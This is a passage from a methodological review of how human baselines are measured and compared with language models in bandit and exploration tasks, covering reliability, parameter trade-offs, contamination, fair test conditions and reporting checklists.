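People also appeared to avoid uncertainty in the drifting game, where their uncertainty weights were negative in both sessions. Witte and colleagues conclude that these games may not suit the study of directed exploration. But their model of the drifting game has no term for people's habit of repeating choices (perseveration), which may largely explain the negative weights, as in Daw's experiment.

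Their other argument, about the payoffs, is harder to dismiss. In their Horizon Task, pulling the less-known machine on the first free choice never changed which machine looked better. With payoffs from an earlier published study, that choice changed the better-looking machine in 12.5 percent of games and improved the estimate in only 9.3 percent. This also helps explain how GPT-3 could have low regret in the task without exploring.

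Neither the payoff factor nor the uncertainty factor was related to self-reported exploration or openness to experience, and neither predicted mood, anxiety or depression. Both correlated with working memory, at 0.37 for payoffs and 0.16 for uncertainty. What looks like an exploration style may therefore partly be the ability to keep track of payoffs, which a language model with the whole history in its prompt doesn't need in the same way.

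### Noise, practice or real change

A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy or that people really change between sessions. To tell these apart, researchers can simulate players whose parameters never change and calculate the ICC the method produces for them.

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) had 69 people play a two-armed game twice, five weeks apart. With the best fitting method, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between sessions was 0.42 for the inverse temperature and 0.22 for each of the learning rates for good and bad news. For simulated players whose parameters stayed the same, the ICCs were 0.81 for the inverse temperature and 0.62 and 0.86 for the two learning rates. Noise therefore explains only part of the instability, and the rest must come from changes in the players or from a model that describes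 them badly. The fitting method also matters, since fitting each person separately gave ICCs of 0.08 to 0.16 for the same parameters.

Practice is one source of change. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people play a two-armed game every week for twelve weeks. The weights on payoffs, relative uncertainty and total uncertainty all rose with practice, and their ICCs were 0.49, 0.61 and 0.62. Both uncertainty weights jumped between the first and second weeks. Better mood was associated with slightly less directed exploration. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* found no clear change between two sessions in how often people repeated a choice in a four-armed game. Because practice can shift some measures and not others, papers that publish a human average should state how much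 practice the players had.

### Do different tasks measure the same thing?

Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, looked for a general tendency to explore in a wider range of tasks. They gave 678 people five tasks and four questionnaires, and 254 of them repeated everything a month later. One task was a five-armed bandit. The others were:

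- the alien game, in which players adjust ten on-off features of an artwork to find what an alien buyer will pay most for
- optional stopping, in which players pay a small fee for each box they open and keep the best value they have found
- the sampling paradigm, in which players try two buttons for free before choosing one to be paid from
- observe or bet, in which players either see which colour a lamp shows and earn nothing, or bet on the colour without seeing the result

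Each behavioural measure was moderately stable, with correlations between sessions of 0.44 to 0.69, but measures from different tasks were barely correlated. The only reliable correlations between tasks were those of the two bandit measures with the number of features that players changed in the alien game (0.17 and 0.23). Most of the others were reliably below 0.2, including the one between the sampling paradigm and observe or bet, two tasks with very similar structures. No statistical model that included a general tendency to explore described the behaviour sensibly.

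Noise is an unlikely explanation, because people's scores were consistent from one block of a task to the next. The study also suggests that earlier findings conflicted because their samples were small. A previous experiment with 56 people reported a correlation of −0.33 between the sampling paradigm and observe or bet, while Anvari and colleagues found +0.44 in a pilot with 38 people. The large sample supported neither figure.

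Both studies found that a person's score in one game is moderately stable and only weakly related to how exploratory they say they are. The studies differ on whether exploration in one game predicts exploration in another. Witte and colleagues suggest that scores on their three games are more closely related because all three are bandits with a few arms, while the other study included tasks about when to stop searching. They also used choice models, which might have revealed a common trait that simple measures miss. The similarity of the games is the better explanation, since switch rates correlated across their games even without modelling.

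If a machine matches people in the Horizon Task, we therefore learn little about how it would compare with them in a different kind of search task. Averaging its exploration scores across different tasks doesn't solve this problem, because people have no general level of exploration to compare the average with.

### When two parameters can replace each other

Another weakness of choice models is that two of their parameters can sometimes explain the same choices. Gershman's model of the two-armed game has one weight on the difference between the estimated payoffs, V, and another on V divided by total uncertainty. Suppose total uncertainty stays near 4. A player with a weight of 0.25 on V and none on the other term behaves almost exactly like a player with no weight on V and a weight of 1 on V/4. If V is 4, both choose the better-looking arm 84 percent of the time. The two players can be told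 apart only when total uncertainty varies. If it falls to 3 and V is still 4, the first player still chooses that arm 84 percent of the time, while the second chooses it 91 percent of the time.

In the data of Witte and colleagues, the two terms correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 on average after the first pull. When they fitted the model to simulated players, the errors in the two weights correlated at −0.79, so a fit that overestimated one weight tended to underestimate the other. The estimated payoff weight was practically zero until they removed the competing term. A difference between people and a machine on either weight alone may therefore reflect how the fit divided the effect between the two terms.

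The information bonus and the decision noise in the Horizon Task can also trade off against each other. If the two machines have the same average so far, a bonus of 4 points with a noise of 5 and a bonus of 8 with a noise of 10 both give a 69 percent chance of choosing the less-known machine. If that machine trails by 8 points, the chance is 31 percent with the first pair of values and 50 percent with the second. Only games with a clear difference in payoffs between the machines can separate the bonus from the noise.

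Perseveration and the learning rate can also have similar effects on choices, which is why habit was so hard to rule out in the studies of good and bad news. Suppose a player expects 0.50 from each of two arms, has an inverse temperature of 5 and loses on arm A. If the player has a learning rate of 0.2, A's value falls to 0.40, and a habit that adds 0.10 to the arm just chosen brings it back to 0.50. A player who ignores losses and has no habit also values A at 0.50, so both choose A again half the time. After a second loss in a row on A, the player with the habit returns to it 40 percent of the time and the other still 50 percent. Telling the two apart takes many such runs of losses, and a short experiment contains few.

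### Average, range or best player

The group average is the easiest baseline to estimate, and it suits claims that a machine does as well as people typically do. But it may not describe any individual player. Players in the five-armed bandit of Anvari and colleagues switched arms on 36 percent of pulls on average, but individuals ranged from never switching to switching every time.

The wide range of human scores makes it easier to claim that a machine behaves like a person, but some of that range is measurement noise. In the experiment of Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, individual directed exploration scores ran from −28 to +54 points, with an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 17.6. A machine that ignored the horizon would score 0, only 0.19 standard deviations below the average person. If the score's reliability is 0.30, as in the three-task study, the true standard deviation is about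 17.6 × √0.30 = 9.6 points, and the machine is 0.35 standard deviations below average. Karvelis and Diaconescu derive the same rule for comparisons between groups, where noise multiplies a standardised difference by the square root of the reliability. Even after this correction, the machine would look like an ordinary person. The group's small average rise distinguishes people from such a machine on this measure, and it takes many games to show that a machine lacks it.

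A baseline taken from the best person's score reflects luck as well as skill. With a reliability of 0.30, the student who scored 54 would be expected to score about 3.4 + 0.30 × (54 − 3.4) = 19 in another session. The top scorers in the four-button game also exceeded an optimal player's expected score. A comparison between a machine and the best people should identify those people in one session and use their scores from the next.

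### Is a second run a second person?

Researchers often run one language model hundreds of times and compare the runs with a group of people, as if each run were a participant. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) instead treated each model as one individual, gave it every questionnaire 100 times, and compared the spread of its answers with people's retest reliability.

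In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model rated somebody's ability from short descriptions. For sentences containing the word "only", the model gave the highest rating every time, while people's ratings varied. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, from the minimum to a very high value made almost no difference. The study concludes that variation between runs is noise around one fixed judgement, while variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. One reason, according to *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), is that simulated participants drawn from one model all share the same knowledge, whatever the prompt.

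Neither study used a bandit, where identical players can end up making very different choices. Two runs that start alike may see different payoffs on their first pulls and settle on different arms. This is how DeepSeek's runs came to vary two and a half times as much as people did in the game with two equally good planets. A wide spread between runs therefore does not prove that they resemble a human population.

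People's switch rates in one session partly predict their switch rates six weeks later. But if a researcher paired run 7 of a model in one game with run 7 in another, the correlation would be zero apart from chance, because nothing carries over between the runs. In the formula for the intraclass correlation (ICC), all the variation between runs counts as error variance, not as variance between people. The closest human counterpart to a set of model runs is one person who plays many times and forgets everything in between.

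Repeated runs are still useful. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated answers to the same prompt made up 11 to 34 percent of all the variation in a creative task, enough that ranking a model by a single answer could misplace it. But repeated runs of one model, however many, provide only one data point for claims about language models in general.

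The small spread between a model's runs can also exaggerate its difference from people. Suppose people's uncertainty bonuses have a standard deviation of 0.85, a model's runs have one of 0.2, and the averages differ by 0.85. Dividing the difference by the human standard deviation gives 1.0. A common alternative, dividing by the square root of the average of the two variances, gives 1.4. The human standard deviation is the better unit for judging how unusual the machine would be among people.

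Participants in a simulated population would need lasting characteristics, which could come from records of real people like those Cross-Centaur used. Researchers would then have to check that simulated participants who switch often in one game also do so in the next.

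## What a fair comparison has to match

Even a stable measure of human exploration is a poor standard for a machine if the people and the machine played different games, or the same game under different conditions. The first table lists the conditions in typical studies from the seven cases.

| Case and studies | People and what they played for | What people saw | What the machine saw and how it answered |
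|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-lose machines: people from Ding and colleagues, models from Wang and colleagues | Students; show-up fee plus a bonus per point | Every past choice and payoff, with averages | A list of past trials; one letter |
| Horizon Task: GPT-3 | Participants in an earlier study, playing for points | Payoffs of the current game | The same payoffs as text; its most probable answer |
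| Fitted choice models: Zhang and colleagues | Online workers for a fixed fee; men in a laboratory for a fee plus a bonus | In the laboratory game, one payoff at a time, with 1.5 seconds per choice | A full list of past payoffs; a bare number, or reasoning first |
| Good and bad outcomes: Claude v1.3 | Participants in earlier studies, winning or losing €0.50 | One payoff at a time | A full list of past payoffs; its most probable answer |
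| Gathering evidence: Guiomar and colleagues | Entrants in a live competition | A graphical game that accepted only valid buttons | A text version; one token, short reasoning or long reasoning |
| Larger search: ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public; about $130 plus $5 per game solved | The game itself | Its own notes, with or without its earlier reasoning |
| Simulated participants: Centaur | Participants in 160 experiments | Whatever each experiment displayed | The whole session as text; a probability for each response |

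The second table gives the size of each comparison, the yardstick and the kind of claim.

| Case | Choices per game | Human sample | Machine sample | Yardstick | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-lose machines | 100 or 200 | 123 people, one game each | 200 runs per condition | A player who knows the odds; choice shares from a 2019 experiment | Behaviour |
| Horizon Task | 1 or 6 free choices | 31 students in 2014; 1,392 people in the data of Luo and colleagues | One session of about 100 trials for Qwen3 | People | Earnings and behaviour |
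| Fitted choice models | 10 or 300 | 45 people with 20 games each; 31 with one | 300 short games or 15 long ones per set-up | People and three algorithms | Earnings and behaviour |
| Good and bad outcomes | 96 | 85 people | 50 runs | People's learning rates | Behaviour |
| Gathering evidence | 2 to 15 presses | 46 people with 100 games each | At least 1,400 games per condition | Optimal policy and people | Earnings and behaviour |
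| Larger search | Open-ended | 342 plays of the 25 public games | A score per model and harness | Median actions of people who finished a level | Earnings |
| Simulated participants | Varies | A tenth of 60,092 people, held out for testing | 32 runs in the game whose arms swap odds | Specialist choice models, then people | Prediction, then behaviour |

Only the button competition and ARC-AGI-3 recruited people specifically to compare them with machines.

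### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics to judge differences between humans and machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at a supported one, so they have some competence that their clumsy hands conceal. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech, but he still never mastered its grammar.

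Firestone suggests three ways to make a test fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He drew these from research on image recognition, but they also apply to bandits, where either side's limits can be imposed on the other.

A machine may fail a task even when it has the ability being tested. Qwen, for example, stopped getting stuck on the worse peer once a calculator worked out the scores. People's wrong final answers in the button game may likewise reflect haste rather than inability, and giving them as long as they like would help to settle this.

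A model can also perform well without having the ability being tested. GPT-3 had low regret in the Horizon Task without exploring, and a model that always prefers Planet X looks like an excellent learner when X is the better planet.

The models chose less well than people which button to press, and this is the difference most likely to be real. It remained when Guiomar and colleagues allowed extended reasoning, though an interface suited to the models might still narrow the gap.

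Critics can also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for this bias, which it defines as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a critic might fault a model for failing to explore "as humans do" in the Horizon Task, even though many people fail that test too.

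### Memory, time and money

A model usually has every past payoff in its prompt, while the men who played the game with drifting payoffs had to remember theirs. A tie with them is therefore less impressive than it seems, and a loss is more serious. Experimenters could make the comparison fairer by showing people their past payoffs or by showing the model only the last few.

It is less clear whether the list needs a summary. Ding and colleagues showed 29 people the full history without the table of averages and pull counts. These participants' average α, the rate at which exploration declines with experience, was 0.449, compared with 0.345 in a control group. That difference could easily be chance in groups this small (p = 0.40). But GPT-4 abandoned the best arm more often without a summary, so a comparison that gives a summary to only one side could favour that side.

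The amount of reasoning a model is allowed matters more. In the button game, the optimal player's success rate is 41.7 points higher with 15 presses than with 2, because more presses provide more evidence. The eight models using extended reasoning gained 40.0 points on average, while set-ups limited to 500 tokens of reasoning gained about 11 and those limited to a single token gained about 3. The three groups contain different models, so the gap can't all be attributed to the reasoning limit. But the effect is also large within a single model, GPT-5. After 15 presses, its final answer had a 52 percent chance of being right, given the evidence, at low effort and an 80 percent chance at high effort.

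The rigid play that Wang and colleagues found is therefore a result about models answering without reasoning. A close human counterpart would be people answering under time pressure. A fuller design, which none of the seven comparisons used, would test people with and without time pressure and models with and without reasoning.

Incentives differ too, since people play for money and a model is only told to earn as much as possible. In the online follow-up by Ding and colleagues, each point was worth £0.03, so the ten-point gap between guessing and perfect play was worth 30 pence. The control group fell only about 17 pence short of perfect play. With so little at stake, some people may have switched arms out of boredom. Doubling the rate did not improve play and still put only 60 pence at stake.

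### Payoff ranges and invalid answers

Players can't tell whether a payoff is good unless they know how large payoffs usually are. In the ten-round game used by Zhang and colleagues, the machines' averages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the first pull pays 8. A player who knows this distribution should stay, because the machine has about a 76 percent chance of being the better one. A player who expects payoffs between 1 and 100 should switch, because the other machine probably pays about 50. A choice model that starts every estimate at 0 would classify this sensible switch as exploration.

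People had an advantage here because each of them played 20 of these games and could learn the usual range from the first few. The models' 300 games were independent, so no model could carry anything over from one game to the next. Stating the range in both sets of instructions would remove this difference.

Invalid answers raise a similar problem because scoring can make formatting errors look like exploration. Wang and colleagues gave zero reward for any answer other than X or Y. Suppose a model always picks the better planet, which pays 75 percent of the time, but 5 of its 100 answers are invalid. It earns 71.25 points on average. A player who makes no formatting errors but visits the worse planet seven or eight times earns about the same, so total reward can't be used to distinguish formatting errors from exploration.

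Guiomar and colleagues were right to also report their main result without the affected games. Whether to count a model's invalid answers depends on the question. A company deciding whether to deploy the model should count them, but a psychologist measuring exploration should not.

### Familiar games and borrowed people

Many of these games are famous, and language models learn from text that describes them. When material from a test ends up in the training data, this is called contamination. A model can't memorise which arm will pay best in a bandit with fresh random payoffs, but it can still have learned how the game works and what people typically do in it.

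A model's prior knowledge of these experiments can distort a comparison. A model that recognises the drifting game may know that payoffs drift without being told, which would lower its regret. A model that has read about the Horizon Task may copy the reported human tendency to choose the less-known machine more often in long games, which would make it look human.

A more direct risk is that a model may have already seen the experimental data. The human choices from the ten-round game are in a public repository. Each participant in the drifting game played one of three payoff sequences prepared in advance, and Zhang and colleagues scored the models on the same three. A model that had seen those sequences would have an unfair advantage, although there is no evidence that any did.

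A researcher can check for contamination by changing the cover story, the labels and the size of the payoffs while keeping the mathematics the same. If a model plays well only in the familiar version, it is probably relying on what it has read. New payoff sequences are also easy to generate. People bring past experience as well, so Ding and colleagues let each person play only once.

Reusing human data from another study saves money and is reasonable when the machine plays the same game, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. The comparison is much weaker when the games differ, as they did for Wang and colleagues.

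Parameters borrowed from other studies need extra care because they depend on the fitting method. Wang and colleagues limited the inverse temperature to values between 0 and 5, and most of their estimates were 4.98 or higher, which they interpreted as highly deterministic choice. But when both planets give a reward 25 percent of the time, the value of the planet a model keeps visiting settles around 0.25, while an untried planet stays at 0. Even at the maximum of 5, the choice formula then gives only a 78 percent chance of staying. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97 percent of losses under the strict settings, so the formula cannot reproduce their play. An estimate of 5 here means the fit hit its limit, and comparing it with a human estimate from a study with a different limit would be meaningless.

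### One result, three verdicts

Suppose a new model plays 1,400 rounds of the button game and names the right button 64 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The table gives the model's score on a scale where guessing is 0 and the reference player is 1.

| Reference | Success rate | The model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 46 people | 60.8% | 1.09 |
| Best of the 46 people | 77% | 0.75 |
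| Optimal policy | 67.8% | 0.91 |

The same score of 64 percent supports the headlines "better than humans", "well short of the best humans" and "close to optimal". The second is the weakest, because the person who scored 77 percent could expect to score at most 67.8 percent in another contest, which would cut the gap from 13 points to 4 or less.

Whether the model is "better than humans" depends on whether the claim is about the 46 participants or people in general. If it is about the participants, the uncertainty comes only from luck in the games. The model's 3.2-point lead then has a margin of error of about 2.9, so the lead is probably real. If the claim is about people in general, differences between people add uncertainty. The participants' scores ranged from 37 to 77 percent, which suggests a standard deviation of about 9 points and raises the margin to about 3.6, so the lead could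 be chance.

Who does better can also depend on the skill being measured. Suppose the model lost 3.0 points through poor presses and 0.8 through wrong final answers, while people lost 1.5 and 5.8. The model is better overall and at drawing conclusions, but worse at collecting evidence, which is the skill that should matter most to somebody who wants an assistant to choose laboratory experiments.

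Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting all three references and stating beforehand which one matters for the decision. The average person is the natural reference for a simulated participant, the best people for a machine that would replace an expert, and the optimal policy for a machine meant to earn reward.

### Standards for human baselines

Most general guidance on human baselines was written for other kinds of test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends that researchers design the test around the differences between people and algorithms, give both the same trials, and follow good practice in psychology. Good practice includes running a pilot, recruiting enough people, checking their attention and reporting how much they vary. One well-known claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images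 rested on a single human annotator.

Cowley and colleagues demonstrated the principles with a task in which 134 online workers and an image classifier learned new object categories. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so nobody could use past experience. People also saw blurred reminders of the categories to keep the task from becoming a memory test.

On hard trials with categories of five examples, the classifier was right 79.6 percent of the time and people 71.9 percent. On hard trials with a category of only one example, the classifier fell to 36.7 percent while people stayed at 70.4 percent. A comparison using only the first kind of trial would have made the classifier look better than people. Bandit studies have the same problem when they test only one horizon or one pair of odds.

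McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give a checklist for the reports that AI companies publish about their models. It covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any test:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- their results with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the machine's
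- the time and resources they had, how the researchers motivated them, and how long they typically spent on a question

The checklist gives partial credit for the basic facts and full credit for the rest. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and found noticeable differences from its criteria.

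McCaslin and colleagues base much of this advice on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They cite its warnings that human samples are often too small, that researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, and that claims of beating the "human average" may not define whose average it is. They also cite its recommendation to calculate the necessary sample size in advance.

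Computer vision benchmarks often lack a human baseline or give few details about it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those omitted the number of participants. One reported a time limit and one reported the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues showed that these details matter by testing 153 people under different conditions. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of 20 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, their accuracy rose from 66.9 to 81.0 percent, and only 6 models beat them. Both human scores are correct, but reporting either without its conditions would mislead readers.

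The bandit studies do better than the vision tests, though unevenly. Ding and colleagues meet nearly every item that concerns people, but they tested no machines. They give the size of each group, describe the recruitment, pay and screen, and include attention checks and a preregistered replication, whose plan they published beforehand.

Guiomar and colleagues come closest to a complete comparison. Their participants received instructions that matched the models' prompts, and the article reports margins of error and states that the human interface blocked invalid choices. Zhang and colleagues report the size and source of both human groups, the uncertainty of the results and the difference between a graphical game and a text prompt. Their human data don't include age, sex or education, so readers can't tell whom the baseline represents. Wang and colleagues meet the fewest criteria. They give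 an average and a standard deviation from the 2019 experiment, but not how many people took part, how they were recruited, what they were paid or how much time they had.

The checklist's rule for tests without people would apply to the studies that compared models only with UCB and Thompson sampling. Those algorithms are a legitimate alternative reference, so the studies would meet the rule if they added a sentence explaining why no people took part.
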